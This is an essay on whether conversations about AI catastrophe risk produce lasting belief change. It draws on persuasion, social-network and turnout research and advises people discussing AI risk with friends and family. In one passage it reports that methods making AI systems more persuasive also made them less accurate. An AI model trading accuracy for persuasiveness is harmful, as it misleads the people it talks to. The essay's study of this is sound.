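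Two other results fit the theory less well. In the trial by Santoro and colleagues, good listening made participants think harder about immigration but didn't make them any more persuaded, even five weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to examine its claims, so its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. They found no sign of this, although the margins of error are wide enough to hide a difference.

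Under the model, the people who are easiest to persuade may also be the least likely to stay persuaded. Hill and colleagues argue that by the last weeks of a presidential campaign, voters who think hard about politics have mostly made up their minds, so those still open to persuasion tend to be less engaged. A relative who has never thought about AI and agrees within an hour may likewise change back.

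Some changes may fade because people were only being polite, which is the demand effect described near the start. In 1978, the psychologists Cook and Flay warned that much of the attitude change in past experiments might have been "elastic shifts" that people made to suit the situation.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as inattention or as telling researchers what they want to hear. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that survived, but politeness could still have inflated the 11 points that disappeared. To measure how much was politeness, researchers could randomly assign half of the participants to answer a seemingly unrelated survey from a different organisation on the same day. Forgetting could not explain a gap between the two sets of answers, because too little time would have passed.

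The Texas trial shows that an effect can fade even when politeness didn't produce it. Interviewers asked voters which candidate they preferred and didn't mention the advertisements, so voters had no reason to flatter anyone. The advertisements' effect still vanished within a week.

### Convinced but not worried

People can also accept a conclusion without feeling that it is true. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, describes this from his own experience in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). When someone mentioned AI risk to him at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but it didn't feel real. He couldn't picture an AI catastrophe, and when he once asked someone at work how to imagine one, the answer was "whirling knives".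 When he thought about nuclear war, by contrast, he pictured burned cities.

He met many others who were convinced by the argument but still had a gut expectation that life would go on as normal. For a while he thought this was a sign that the argument might be wrong. Then a new generation of chatbots arrived. He had expected AI to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he used them. He concluded that his gut expectations had not reflected information he already had.

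Carlsmith is explaining why worry rises when AI improves, but the same gap could also make worry fade after a conversation. A listener might sincerely agree one evening that AI could end civilisation, then wake up the next day to a world that looks the same as before. Carlsmith mentions something similar about the idea that people live in a computer simulation. He takes the argument for it seriously, but says his gut "forgets about it easily".

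Researchers could test this explanation by asking people, right after a conversation and again months later, how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much it worries them. If Carlsmith's distinction explains the fading, their probability estimates should drop less than their worry, and a vivid demonstration should bring some of the worry back. Carlsmith's reaction to the chatbots fits the second prediction, but that is one person's account of his own past.

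He thinks people should try to close the gap in advance. In an earlier report, he had estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that developers would build sufficiently advanced AI by then. Since the catastrophe required the advanced AI, his figures implied a risk of about 8% if it were built (5 divided by 65). He then imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and realised he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He decided his 5% was too low.

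His rule is that a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be alarmingly capable. If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. It will probably rise later, but the average change is zero, because the 80% chance of an 8-point rise is balanced by the 20% chance of a 32-point drop.

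So nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever rise tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but sees a 50% chance of one day putting it at 10% is contradicting themselves. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should be almost certain that nothing will ever give them much hope.

Ruth's uncle Alan said he would become less confident if someone showed him an escaped AI that people couldn't stop. Ruth could ask how likely he thinks he is to see one. If he thinks it quite likely, his confidence of nine out of ten should already be lower. If he thinks it very unlikely, his answers are consistent, and they have found what they disagree about.

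### Why some changes last

The change in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted partly because of the subject. Most of these theories are false, so people who looked into theirs after the conversation would mostly have found more reasons to doubt it. On policy questions, people keep hearing good arguments for both sides. AI risk is closer to policy, because a listener who reads about it later will find well-informed people who disagree with the speaker. But the subject can't be the whole explanation, since the newspaper opinion pieces were about policy and their effect lasted at least a month.

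Prior knowledge may matter as well. Hill and colleagues also studied the 2006 campaigns for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives. The advertisements seemed to have a larger immediate effect than in the presidential race, but its half-life was only one or two days, and the researchers could detect no long-term effect. This is possibly because voters know less about these candidates, so each new message moves them further and the next one moves them again. The evidence is limited because few of these campaigns advertised early enough for researchers to measure a long-term effect.

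If the same is true of AI risk, the newcomers at the Harvard event would be the most likely to drift back. The conspiracy study gives some reason to doubt this simple account. Its participants already had a theory and could describe their evidence for it, yet their beliefs changed a lot and the change lasted. They had probably never heard a detailed answer to their own reasons before.

According to the elaboration likelihood model, people think harder about things that matter to them, which should make any change of mind last longer. But personal relevance can also make the initial change smaller. In the conspiracy study, belief fell less among people who said the theory was important to their view of the world. It fell by about 6 points among those who rated it most important, compared with 12 to 17 points for participants as a whole in the two main experiments. A listener who works in AI,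 or who has invested their savings in it, may be hard to persuade for the same reason.

Speakers can do more about the quality of their evidence than about any other factor. In the conspiracy study, a professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 claims by the AI and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on mind control. Their belief didn't fall, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. This suggests that the AI's success depended on the facts and not just on its fluency.

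Costello and colleagues think the change lasted because participants seriously considered the evidence, but they acknowledge that they can't confirm this, since every conversation mixed arguments with social cues. In the *Levers* experiments, by contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also made them less accurate. It is plausible that true claims persuade people for longer than false ones, since people may later discover that a claim was false, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show it. Testing it would require an experiment that randomly varies the accuracy of the claims and measures people's beliefs again later.

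### When fading is a reasonable correction

A listener whose worry fades may be correcting a mistake. If a speaker claimed that an escaped AI had tried to destroy a company, and the listener later reads METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, the listener is right to lower their estimate of the risk. Even a speaker who says nothing false can leave a listener too worried, because the listener has spent an hour hearing mainly one side. When they later hear the other side, some of that worry should fade.

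Estimates can also fall because time passes without a catastrophe. A reader of Carlsmith's essay imagined someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe each year until 2050 and none after that. In 2026, this person should put the total risk at about 21%. After ten quiet years, only 14 years of risk are left, so the estimate should be about 13%. A survey would show a large drop in concern, even though the person's view of the danger hadn't changed.

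Someone who expects only much more capable AI to be dangerous should react differently. Ten years of little progress would reassure them, but ten years of rapid progress without a catastrophe could make them more worried, even if it reasonably reassured others, because the dangerous systems would be closer.

News of an alarming incident can also raise a person's worry, and later news can lower it again if developers respond with barriers that hold. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self's judgement over his present judgement, because his future self will have seen more. He applies this to good news too, and says that if he one day meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than expected, he should accept that he had been missing something.

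He makes an exception for known biases. People who are afraid of flying know that they will think a crash is more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't adopt that higher estimate in advance. Someone who panics whenever AI is in the headlines might have reason to trust the estimate they make on a quieter day.

The effects of news can fade too. Hill and colleagues cite research in which reports of American casualties in Iraq reduced support for the war, an effect with a half-life of about 30 days. So a friend who seems newly convinced in the week after an AI incident may be reacting mostly to the headlines, and could return to their usual view a few months later whatever the speaker said.

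## How friends, family and groups sustain or undo a new belief

Suppose Maya spends an evening with a friend who is worried about AI, and ends up agreeing that people could lose control of it. Her husband, sister and best friend have never mentioned the subject. Nobody asks her about it, so she never has to repeat the reasons and gradually forgets them. Her sister may tease her if she brings it up, so Maya says nothing, and takes the others' silence to mean that everyone disagrees.

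She may well be wrong. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If Maya's three companions were randomly chosen American adults, the chance that none of them shared the concern would be about 2% (0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27). The real chance is higher, because friends and relatives tend to think alike, but silence is still poor evidence of disagreement. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people in a group privately hold a view and each assumes that the others don't.

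Open disagreement puts a different kind of pressure on Maya. The social psychologist Theodore Newcomb thought that two people who like each other but disagree about something feel a strain and tend to move towards agreement over time. Converse's memoir of his colleague, *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, traces the idea to Fritz Heider's work on how people keep their likes and dislikes consistent. If Maya's sister calls AI risk nonsense, Maya can relieve the strain by winning her over, thinking less of her judgement or dropping the worry. Dropping the worry is probably easiest, because Maya has had it for only a day and has known her sister for thirty years.

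Solomon Asch measured how much one ally helps a person resist a group. In experiments described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), students said which of three lines was the same length as a fourth, after several people secretly working for Asch had all given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the group in 37% of these judgements, although people on their own almost never made a mistake. When one other person in the room answered correctly, the students gave in about a quarter as often. When that partner joined the majority partway through, the mistakes came back.

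A persuaded listener who loses touch with the one friend who agreed is in a loosely similar position. But Asch's students could see the right answer, and many of those who gave the group's wrong answer didn't believe it, so his experiments are better evidence of what people will say in a group than of what they believe.

### Reference groups and the Bennington students

A person's reference group is the set of people whose opinions they use as a standard for their own. The sociologist Herbert Hyman coined the term in 1942, in a study of how people judge their own status. In *Reflections on Reference Groups*, Hyman (1960) complained that researchers had since come to treat reference groups almost entirely as sources of attitudes, and had neglected how people use them to judge themselves. Maya's colleagues could affect her in both ways. She might adopt their view of AI, or she might notice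 that she is the only one losing sleep over it and conclude that she is an anxious person.

Hyman also warned against guessing who belongs to someone's reference group. People can compare themselves with groups they know only in imagination, and over half of the people in his original study used particular individuals as a standard. A listener's family may therefore have less influence than one admired colleague. A speaker can ask whose opinion on AI the listener would trust.

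The classic study of a group changing its members' views took place at Bennington College, a small, experimental women's college in Vermont. When Newcomb joined the staff in 1934, the country was in the Depression. Most of the students came from rich and often deeply conservative families, but the teachers were not conservative. From 1935 he repeatedly measured students' political attitudes and found that students became more liberal the longer they stayed.

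Newcomb's book *Personality and Social Change* (1943) reports a straw vote from the 1936 presidential election. The Republican candidate, Alf Landon, got the votes of 62% of first-year students, 43% of second-years and 15% of third- and fourth-years, although most parents of students in every year favoured him. All the students had lived through the same national events, so the news alone can't explain the difference between the years. Newcomb thought it unlikely that conservative students dropping out accounted for the trend.

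According to Converse, the students who changed most were those most involved in college life and most respected by their peers. Students also tended to rate more liberal classmates as closer friends, according to seminar notes on Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb's *Political Attitudes over the Lifespan* (1991). A student who kept her parents' politics instead of becoming more liberal may therefore have missed out on some friendship and respect.

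Families still mattered. According to the same notes, about 60% of the women from conservative families stayed Republican, while 90% of those from liberal families stayed liberal. The first figure seems to conflict with the straw vote, but 1936 was a Democratic landslide, and some students may have preferred Roosevelt that year without giving up their family's party.

About 1960, Newcomb went back to the same women, who were by then middle-aged. Their views had changed little in the two decades since they left Bennington, and those who had become liberal at college were as stable in their views as those who had arrived liberal. Newcomb's explanation was that many of them had found similar company after college, marrying men and making friends who shared their politics. The women who ended up among conservatives were more likely to have drifted back toward conservatism.

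Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb interviewed the women again in the 1980s. The grant summary on Grantome describes a plan to reach about 400 of them by telephone, which would mean the same people's politics had been measured three times over about fifty years. Few studies of persuasion follow anyone for even six months.

This evidence is weaker because the women were not randomly assigned to Bennington or to their husbands. A woman who is already liberal is more likely to marry a liberal, so her marriage may reflect her existing beliefs rather than help sustain them. Research on college students in general has the same problem. *Gender differential effect of college on political orientation* reports that political changes during college tend to last long into later life, but that studies disagree about how much of the change college causes after accounting for what students were like beforehand.

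### Joining through people

In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied people who took up a belief that almost everyone they knew would have found absurd. They belonged to a small religious group on the American West Coast that expected the present world to end within a few years. The group was an early branch of what became known as the Unification Church.

Lofland and Stark watched people join a religious group, or nearly join and turn back, and identified seven conditions for conversion. Some were personal, such as being under strain and looking for a religious answer to it. Converts also formed a close tie with a member, had few outside ties strong enough to hold them back, and then spent a great deal of time with the group. People whose friends and relatives were nearby and opposed the group usually didn't join. Lofland and Stark concluded that converting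 largely meant coming to accept one's friends' opinions.

Lofland and Stark also distinguished people who only professed the belief from people who reorganised their lives around it. They thought the second kind of conversion needed day-to-day contact with other believers. This may be relevant to someone who sincerely agrees about AI risk over dinner and then does nothing. But the study followed only a couple of dozen converts to one unusual group, and Lofland and Stark derived their conditions for conversion from the same cases the conditions were meant to explain.

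David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson found a similar pattern in larger numbers in *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980). Roughly four in five American followers of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, had joined through someone they already knew. Hare Krishna was the exception among the movements they compared, recruiting mostly strangers in public places. It expected members to cut their outside ties, so they had few outside friends left to recruit. Snow and his colleagues concluded that joining depends mainly on having a tie to a member and no competing ties.

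Figures like these can't show how persuasive friendship is, because they leave out the friends who said no. If every member of a movement told ten friends about it and one of the ten joined, nearly all the new members would have come through a friend, even though nine in ten friends refused.

Doug McAdam avoided part of this problem by studying people who had all volunteered for the same cause. In 1964 the Freedom Summer project took mostly white students from the North to Mississippi to register Black voters, at risk to their lives. Of the applicants in McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), 720 went and 239 withdrew after the organisers accepted them. Both groups' application forms showed strong support for the cause, so belief alone couldn't explain who went. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to others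 who were going.

McAdam later sent questionnaires to 212 people who had gone and 118 who had not. According to seminar notes on his *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), the volunteers remained more politically active in the long term. In the years just after the project, the most active were those who had stayed in touch with other volunteers. Contact may have sustained their commitment, or the most committed people may have had the most reason to keep in touch.

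Friends can also make it easier to give up a belief. Charlie Veitch was well known among people who think the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. The BBC took him and several other believers to meet demolition experts and officials, and he was the only one who changed his mind. Former allies accused him of taking bribes and harassed his family, but he didn't return to his old belief. David McRaney, who tells the story in *How Minds Change* (2022), points out that Veitch had already begun to make friends in a different circle, so he had less to lose than the others. They had all seen the same evidence, which suggests that it was not enough by itself. But we can't tell from one case whether Veitch's new friends were why he changed his mind.

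### Beliefs that need more than one supporter

Changing a person's belief may take several friends, though one is enough to pass on a cold or a piece of news. Someone who hears about AI risk from a single acquaintance can put it down to that person's temperament, which is harder to do when three sensible friends say the same. An odd-sounding view is also less embarrassing to repeat if others already hold it. When people adopt a belief or behaviour only after several of their contacts have, its spread is called complex contagion.

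Damon Centola tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He recruited 1,528 people through health websites and gave each a set of anonymous "health buddies" in an online community. He randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered kind, a person's buddies were often also each other's buddies, while in the other kind the links were random, so they seldom were. People in the two kinds of network had the same number of buddies and couldn't choose or change them.

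Centola tested how signing up for a health forum spread through clustered networks and networks with random links. He started with one person in each network, and whenever somebody signed up, their buddies got an email about it. On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks signed up, compared with 38% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks. If one email were enough, the behaviour should have spread further in the random networks, because each new member would have reached people who hadn't yet heard. People were more likely to sign up after a second email than after one. A third helped a little more, and further emails made no clear difference. People who had received several emails were also more likely to return to the forum after joining.

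Centola assigned connections between people at random, so the result can't come from people choosing similar friends. The finding about who returned to the forum is the most relevant to whether a change lasts, but people who received several emails before signing up were not a random group. Joining a free forum is also much easier than holding a view that one's family thinks is silly. If such an easy step takes some social support, a harder one might take more, although the experiment didn't test that.

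An invented example shows how such a rule would affect a change of mind. Suppose everyone has four close friends and keeps a new belief only if at least two of them share it. In each row of the table, four people have just come to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and none of their friends outside these four agrees.

| How the four converts know one another | Friends who agree with each convert | What happens |
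|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | All four revert |
| As two separate pairs | 1 | All four revert |
| In a ring, each knowing two of the others | 2 | All four keep the belief, but if one drops it, the rest follow |
| Everyone knows everyone | 3 | All four keep the belief, even if one of them later drops it |

Under this rule, someone with only one friend who agrees reverts, just like someone with none. In the ring, if one person leaves, two others have only one such friend each, so they revert, and the last person then has none. When all four know one another, the remaining three still have two such friends each after one person leaves. Although the conversations were equally convincing in every row, a survey some months later could find that everyone had kept the belief or that nobody had.

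People don't all follow one rule. Häggström has worried about AI for years among friends who don't believe in the risk, so his threshold seems to be low. Some people would revert after finding a good objection, even if three of their friends shared the new belief. The rule also applies whether or not a belief is true, so someone with two friends who think the danger is hype could hold on to that view just as firmly.

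### Influence or resemblance

All of these patterns except Centola's could arise even if friends had no effect on one another. People tend to choose friends and partners who are already like them, which sociologists call homophily. *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes* measured how alike couples were on several broad political attitudes, including a general readiness to believe in conspiracies. On a scale where 0 means partners are no more alike than strangers and 1 means they are identical, the couples in its two samples scored between 0.33 and 0.57. Pairing up by demographic traits didn't explain the similarity. The couples could have agreed before they met, or grown more alike since.

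Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas explained in a 2011 paper why it is so hard to tell whether friends influence each other or were already alike. If someone jumps off a bridge after a friend does, the friend's example may have inspired them. They may also have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may have been collapsing under both of them. Shalizi and Thomas showed that if an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, observing a network can't in general separate influence from resemblance, even when researchers know who changed first.

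Two friends may have met because they both enjoy abstract arguments. If one reads about AI risk in January and becomes worried, and the other does the same in March, it would look to an observer as if the worry had spread from one to the other, even if they had never discussed it.

The strongest recent evidence of influence outside experiments comes from New Zealand. *Intimate Partners' Political Influence* (Fluit, Overall and colleagues, 2025) used ten yearly surveys of 1,613 mixed-sex couples. It compared each person's support for a party with their own usual level, not with other people's. When one partner's support rose above its usual level, the other's tended to be above its usual level a year later. This happened with six parties, and with one exception women and men influenced each other about equally.

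This comparison accounts for similarities between partners that don't change, such as both having grown up in left-wing families, but not for similarities in how they respond to new events. If both care about taxes but one follows the news more closely, a tax rise could change that partner's views this year and the other's the next. Influence is still the simplest explanation, since couples live together and talk, and it would also help explain why the Bennington women's views lasted. But couples vote for parties every few years, while many may never discuss AI.

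After Bennington, Newcomb spent two years studying male students who moved into the same house as strangers. For *The Acquaintance Process* (1961), he measured their attitudes from the time they arrived, so he could see whether agreement came before friendship. To a large extent it did, and students who already agreed when they met tended to become friends. Friends are therefore alike partly because people choose friends who already agree with them, even among housemates who see one another every day.

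Costello and colleagues tested whether a belief is harder to shift when a person's friends share it, as it should be if friends help sustain beliefs. The test was part of the second of their experiments in which an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories. Before the conversation, participants rated how many of the people close to them had ever agreed with the theory, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). The AI's effect was not detectably smaller for people whose friends agreed. Among those who answered 80 or more, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

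That is weaker evidence against the social explanation than it sounds. The effect shrank by an estimated 0.065 points for each point on the slider, or 6.5 points from one end to the other. The plausible range for that end-to-end change runs from a 19-point decrease to a 6-point increase, and the average effect was only 13 points. The data are therefore compatible with friends making no difference or cancelling the effect completely. Costello and colleagues also planned the analysis only after collecting the data.

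The timing of the second rating matters as much as the margin of error, because participants gave it straight after the conversation, alone at a computer, before they could have told a friend they had changed their mind. If other people undo new beliefs by teasing, arguing or never mentioning the subject, they hadn't yet had time to do so.

The earlier conspiracy experiments provide a better test, because their effect had hardly faded after two months. Most participants had presumably gone back to the same friends and relatives, and they still kept their new opinion. Returning to the same people therefore doesn't always undo a change of mind. The social explanation could still be right if giving up a conspiracy theory usually moves someone closer to what the people around them think, while starting to worry about extinction does the opposite. Nobody has compared the two directly.

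It is also unclear why most of the effect in the British policy conversations disappeared. Participants had argued about specific proposals that their friends may never have discussed, so their friends' open disapproval seems an unlikely cause. A lack of reminders could have contributed, but that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary forgetting.

An experiment could separate influence from selection by randomizing how many of a person's friends have the same conversation. Researchers could recruit several hundred groups of four friends. In half of the groups, one randomly chosen person would talk with someone about AI risk and the other three about something unrelated. In the other half, all four would have the conversation about AI risk, each separately. In additional control groups, all four would talk about something unrelated. Six months later, the researchers would compare the people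 who had been persuaded alone with those whose friends had heard the same case.

Randomly assigning people to the two kinds of group should make both sets equally fond of abstract arguments and equally prone to worry. If friends sustain beliefs, more of the original effect should remain in the groups where all four took part. If the effect fades equally in both, selection becomes the better explanation of why believers cluster together.

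Even a clear difference would not show how friends sustain the belief. Friends who have all heard the case might do so by approving of the belief, or by reminding one another of the reasons and finding better ones. The researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking participants to explain the argument as well as rate the risk. People who keep the belief only because their friends approve of it should be as worried as the others but no better at explaining why.

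### When a group keeps a belief alive whether or not it is true

Personal ties seem to bring people into communities that worry about AI. In Rethink Priorities' repeated surveys of the effective altruism community, respondents regularly name a personal contact as one of the main ways they first heard of it. Like the figures on Buddhist converts, these answers come only from people who joined. The movement also has several causes, and hearing about it from a friend is different from being persuaded by that friend that AI is dangerous.

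Critics say that such communities would sustain the belief even if it were false. Members tend to befriend, live with and work for one another, so doubting the danger can put a person's friendships and salary at risk. This can happen without anyone intending it. When the Finnish data scientist hid her doubts from her local group, for example, other members could have counted her as one more person who agreed.

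Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, described some of the dangers of groups built around a cause in two 2007 essays, long before AI risk was a public subject. In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, he argued that any such group will slide towards treating doubters as enemies unless its members keep working to prevent it. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, he described how a group can become more extreme when its moderates leave.

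Suppose five members of a group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%, an average of 30%. The two least worried get tired of arguing and stop coming. The average among the remaining three is 45%, although nobody has changed their mind. A newcomer now finds a higher average and no one arguing for a low estimate. The average rose through selection, but this can lead to influence if the newcomer adjusts their own estimate to what everyone in the group seems to think.

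*Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes* cites research suggesting that people who seldom meet opposing political views are more likely to hold extreme ones and to regard other views as illegitimate. The research also suggests that they are less able to give arguments for their own position, which is a reason to doubt that a supportive group will make a belief better founded, even if it helps the belief last.

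Agreement among friends is only good evidence if they reached their views separately. Take a listener who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and has four friends who believe in it. Suppose a friend who looks into it independently is twice as likely to end up convinced if the danger is real as if it isn't. Four such friends would double the odds four times, to 16 to 19, or about 46%. If one friend looked into it and the other three took that friend's word for it, the odds would double only once, to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. The listener hears four people agree in both cases, and has to ask each of them how they came to their view to tell which case it is.

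Friends and employers influence sceptics too. An engineer at an AI company may find that worrying about extinction makes conversations with colleagues awkward, and someone whose friends all laugh at "doomers" may never hear the argument from a person who takes it seriously. When a community reinforces its members' beliefs, the number of members who share them is poor evidence that the beliefs are right, though the reinforcement doesn't show that they are wrong.

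Worried people can change their minds too, and several lowered their risk estimates during the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project. If Maya joins a group that shares her new worry, she could ask whether anyone there has become less worried, and whether the others still spend time with them.

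## Following up and checking whether the change lasted

Maya's friend can't control what Maya's husband and sister think about AI risk, but can help her remember the reasons and find other people to discuss them with. There don't seem to be any trials of follow-ups to conversations about AI risk, so the evidence comes from other subjects, mainly misinformation, climate change and voting.

### Returning to the subject

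Some of the best evidence on reminders comes from research on "psychological inoculation", in which researchers warn people about a misleading message and explain how it works before they see it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, participants read a warning about a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. They resisted the petition better than a control group by 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. A group that reread the warning after about eight days was still ahead by 0.48 at 29 days. Rereading clearly helped people remember the warning, but the difference in resistance between people who read it once and those who read it twice could be due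 to chance.

In another experiment, people watched a video on how to spot emotional manipulation in social media posts, and some watched a second video nine days later. After 29 days, people who had seen only the first video kept 78% of the original effect. Those who watched the same video again, or watched a reminder of the threat from misinformation, kept about 86%. Those whose second video reviewed how to spot manipulation kept the full effect. Maertens and colleagues use these percentages only to describe their sample. In a third experiment, which used a game, they detected no effect after a month, with or without a second round.

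Across the experiments, how much people remembered predicted their resistance to misinformation better than how motivated they felt. This suggests that a speaker will achieve more by going over the reasons again than by repeating how dangerous AI might be. But Maertens and colleagues wanted people to retain a defence against misinformation, so any fading was a loss. A listener whose worry about AI has faded may have heard a good objection, so the speaker should ask what they think now before going over the reasons again.

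Waiting for the listener to bring the subject up is considerate, but the listener may never do so. *The Relationship between Social Norms, Avoidance, Future Orientation, and Willingness to Engage* cites a 2020 American survey in which 64% of people said they rarely or never discussed global warming with family and friends. At the end of the first conversation, the speaker can ask, "Would you mind if I came back to this when there's news?" If the listener minds, the speaker should leave it there. Nobody knows whether several conversations add up to a larger change or only replace what has faded, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

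### A source to read and a chance to explain it

ControlAI tells speakers to end with a concrete next step or a way to learn more, and offers a weekly email roundup of AI news. The email is a regular reminder, but it comes from a campaign group, so a listener who reads nothing else will hear mostly one side.

One source that addresses the listener's doubt is probably more useful. The Finnish data scientist's friends sent her plenty of links, but few dealt with what she had asked. Ruth's uncle Alan wants to know whether people can stop an AI that gets out, so Ruth could send him METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He could check her account against it, and some of it supports his side. Later she could ask "Did it answer your question?", which sounds less like checking homework than "Did you read it?"

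The speaker can also invite the listener to explain the matter in their own words. Psychologists call it self-persuasion when people come up with arguments themselves instead of hearing them from someone else. Recalling an argument may also make it easier to remember later. Maertens and colleagues think that quizzing people helped the effect last, although they infer this from comparing two separate experiments.

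Direct evidence for self-persuasion is thin. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a test of 11 ways to influence people's views and behaviour on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, but by only 2.6%. The effects of all 11 methods were small and largely limited to people who weren't climate sceptics. The letter also made people think about someone who would live with the consequences, so we can't tell whether using their own words made the difference.

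A better reason to ask for an explanation is that it shows the speaker what the listener understood. Maya's friend could ask, "How would you put it to your sister, and what would she say back?" If Maya answers that AIs will come to hate people, her friend can correct a misunderstanding that her sister would have challenged. Asking for the sister's reply too is important because someone who has just argued aloud for one side may feel obliged to keep defending it.

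### A small action, and who suggests it

People often mean to do something and never do it. An implementation intention is a plan that specifies when, where and how a person will act, such as "I'll write to my representative on Sunday after lunch" rather than just "I should write to my representative".

In *Turnout Nation*, Green and McClellan (2020) evaluated a campaign that used such plans in American local elections. The campaign recruited 43 "captains", most of whom named about 20 friends, relatives or acquaintances, and a random half of each list became the captain's targets. It told captains to get a promise to vote from each target, help them make a plan, send reminders and ask for a selfie afterwards. Turnout was 32% among the people the captains left alone and 13.2 percentage points higher among the targets. Green and McClellan measured turnout from official records, so people who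 falsely claimed to have voted out of politeness can't have inflated the result.

The effect was 17.1 points in Ohio, where an organiser followed up with the captains almost daily, and 9.5 points elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much the plans contributed. The plans were also for something most people already approve of. A plan won't help a listener who doubts that the letter is worth writing, and a speaker who presses for a plan may get a promise the listener never meant to keep.

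Contact from a friend seems to be more effective than contact from a stranger, at least for getting people to vote. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, by Schein, Vafa and colleagues, studied an app that people used to text their friends before the 2018 US midterm elections. The app randomly skipped about one in 20 of the friends a user planned to text. Among people who would get a text only if the app didn't skip them, receiving one raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 15.3. About 98% of the messages used the app's standard wording or something very close to it, so the senders' eloquence probably contributed little to the effect.

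In the same elections, texts from campaigns raised turnout by 0.25 points, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. Columbia News' *Friend-to-Friend Texting Increases Voter Turnout* reports that door-to-door canvassing usually raises turnout by around 6 points. These figures come from separate studies of different voters. A fairer test would randomly assign people to receive the same message from either a friend or a stranger.

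Zucker (2020), in *The impact of a relational contact*, reviewed 15 studies and estimated that contact from a friend raises turnout by about 2.8 percentage points. For most of the studies, he had to guess how many friends the volunteers had contacted, and his organisation promotes the method. In the largest study, volunteers messaged about 1% of the more than 11 million contacts on their lists.

Reminding volunteers of their pledge doesn't necessarily help. In *High-traffic relational pledge collection* (2024), canvassers in four states asked people in busy places to pledge to remind up to five friends to vote. Reminding them of the pledge had a negligible effect on their own turnout and on their friends'. A speaker who asks a newly worried listener to "tell your friends" shouldn't count on the listener doing so.

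All of these trials measured voting, and the evidence on beliefs is weaker. Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, surveyed the same people twice. People who discussed global warming with friends and family later learned more about how far scientists agree, and those who saw more agreement became more convinced and more worried. Accepting the science was also followed by more discussion. This was not an experiment, so something else, such as a growing interest in the news, could have increased both discussion and acceptance. Bond, who studied how attitudes pass between people who live together, notes that earlier experiments on couples and housemates had covered voting but not social attitudes.

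### Courses, reading groups and campaign groups

A listener may need support from more than one person to keep a new belief, so a speaker can introduce them to other people who discuss AI risk. The listener should know what a group is for before meeting it. PauseAI and ControlAI want members of the public to press for limits on AI, so they suit someone who has already decided to act. An undecided listener would do better in a reading group, especially one that includes a thoughtful sceptic. The group can be as small as two or three friends who read the same article and meet to discuss it over a drink.

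Introductory courses lie somewhere in between. BlueDot Impact runs facilitated courses on AI safety. Wilson credits its facilitators with improving the small study of four texts described earlier, an example of a course leading to work that takes real effort. But he already wanted to build a mass movement, so that motive can't be credited to the course.

Retention figures for these courses and groups are hard to find, and a published figure could easily mislead. Suppose 100 people start a course, 60 finish it, 45 of those answer a survey a year later, and 36 say they still take AI risk seriously. The organisers could truthfully report that 80% of respondents were still concerned, although they know this about only 36% of the people who started. Those 36 might also have been just as concerned without the course, because they had chosen to join it. Organisers with more applicants than places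 could solve this problem by awarding the places by lottery and surveying all the applicants a year later.

### Telling a lasting change from politeness

Wilson thanks his friends and family for listening to him talk about AI risk for months, whether they were interested or "just too polite to tell me to stop". Most speakers likewise can't easily tell interest from politeness. Even a friend who sincerely says "you really made me think" may say that to everyone.

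A better sign is the listener raising the subject unprompted, since people seldom discuss even global warming with those close to them. But the listener may just be showing kindness, as people do when they ask about a friend's hobby, or may have seen an AI incident in the news. The sign is stronger if the listener brings up AI when the speaker isn't there. If Maya's sister says that Maya has started asking her about AI, Maya probably isn't doing it to be polite to the speaker.

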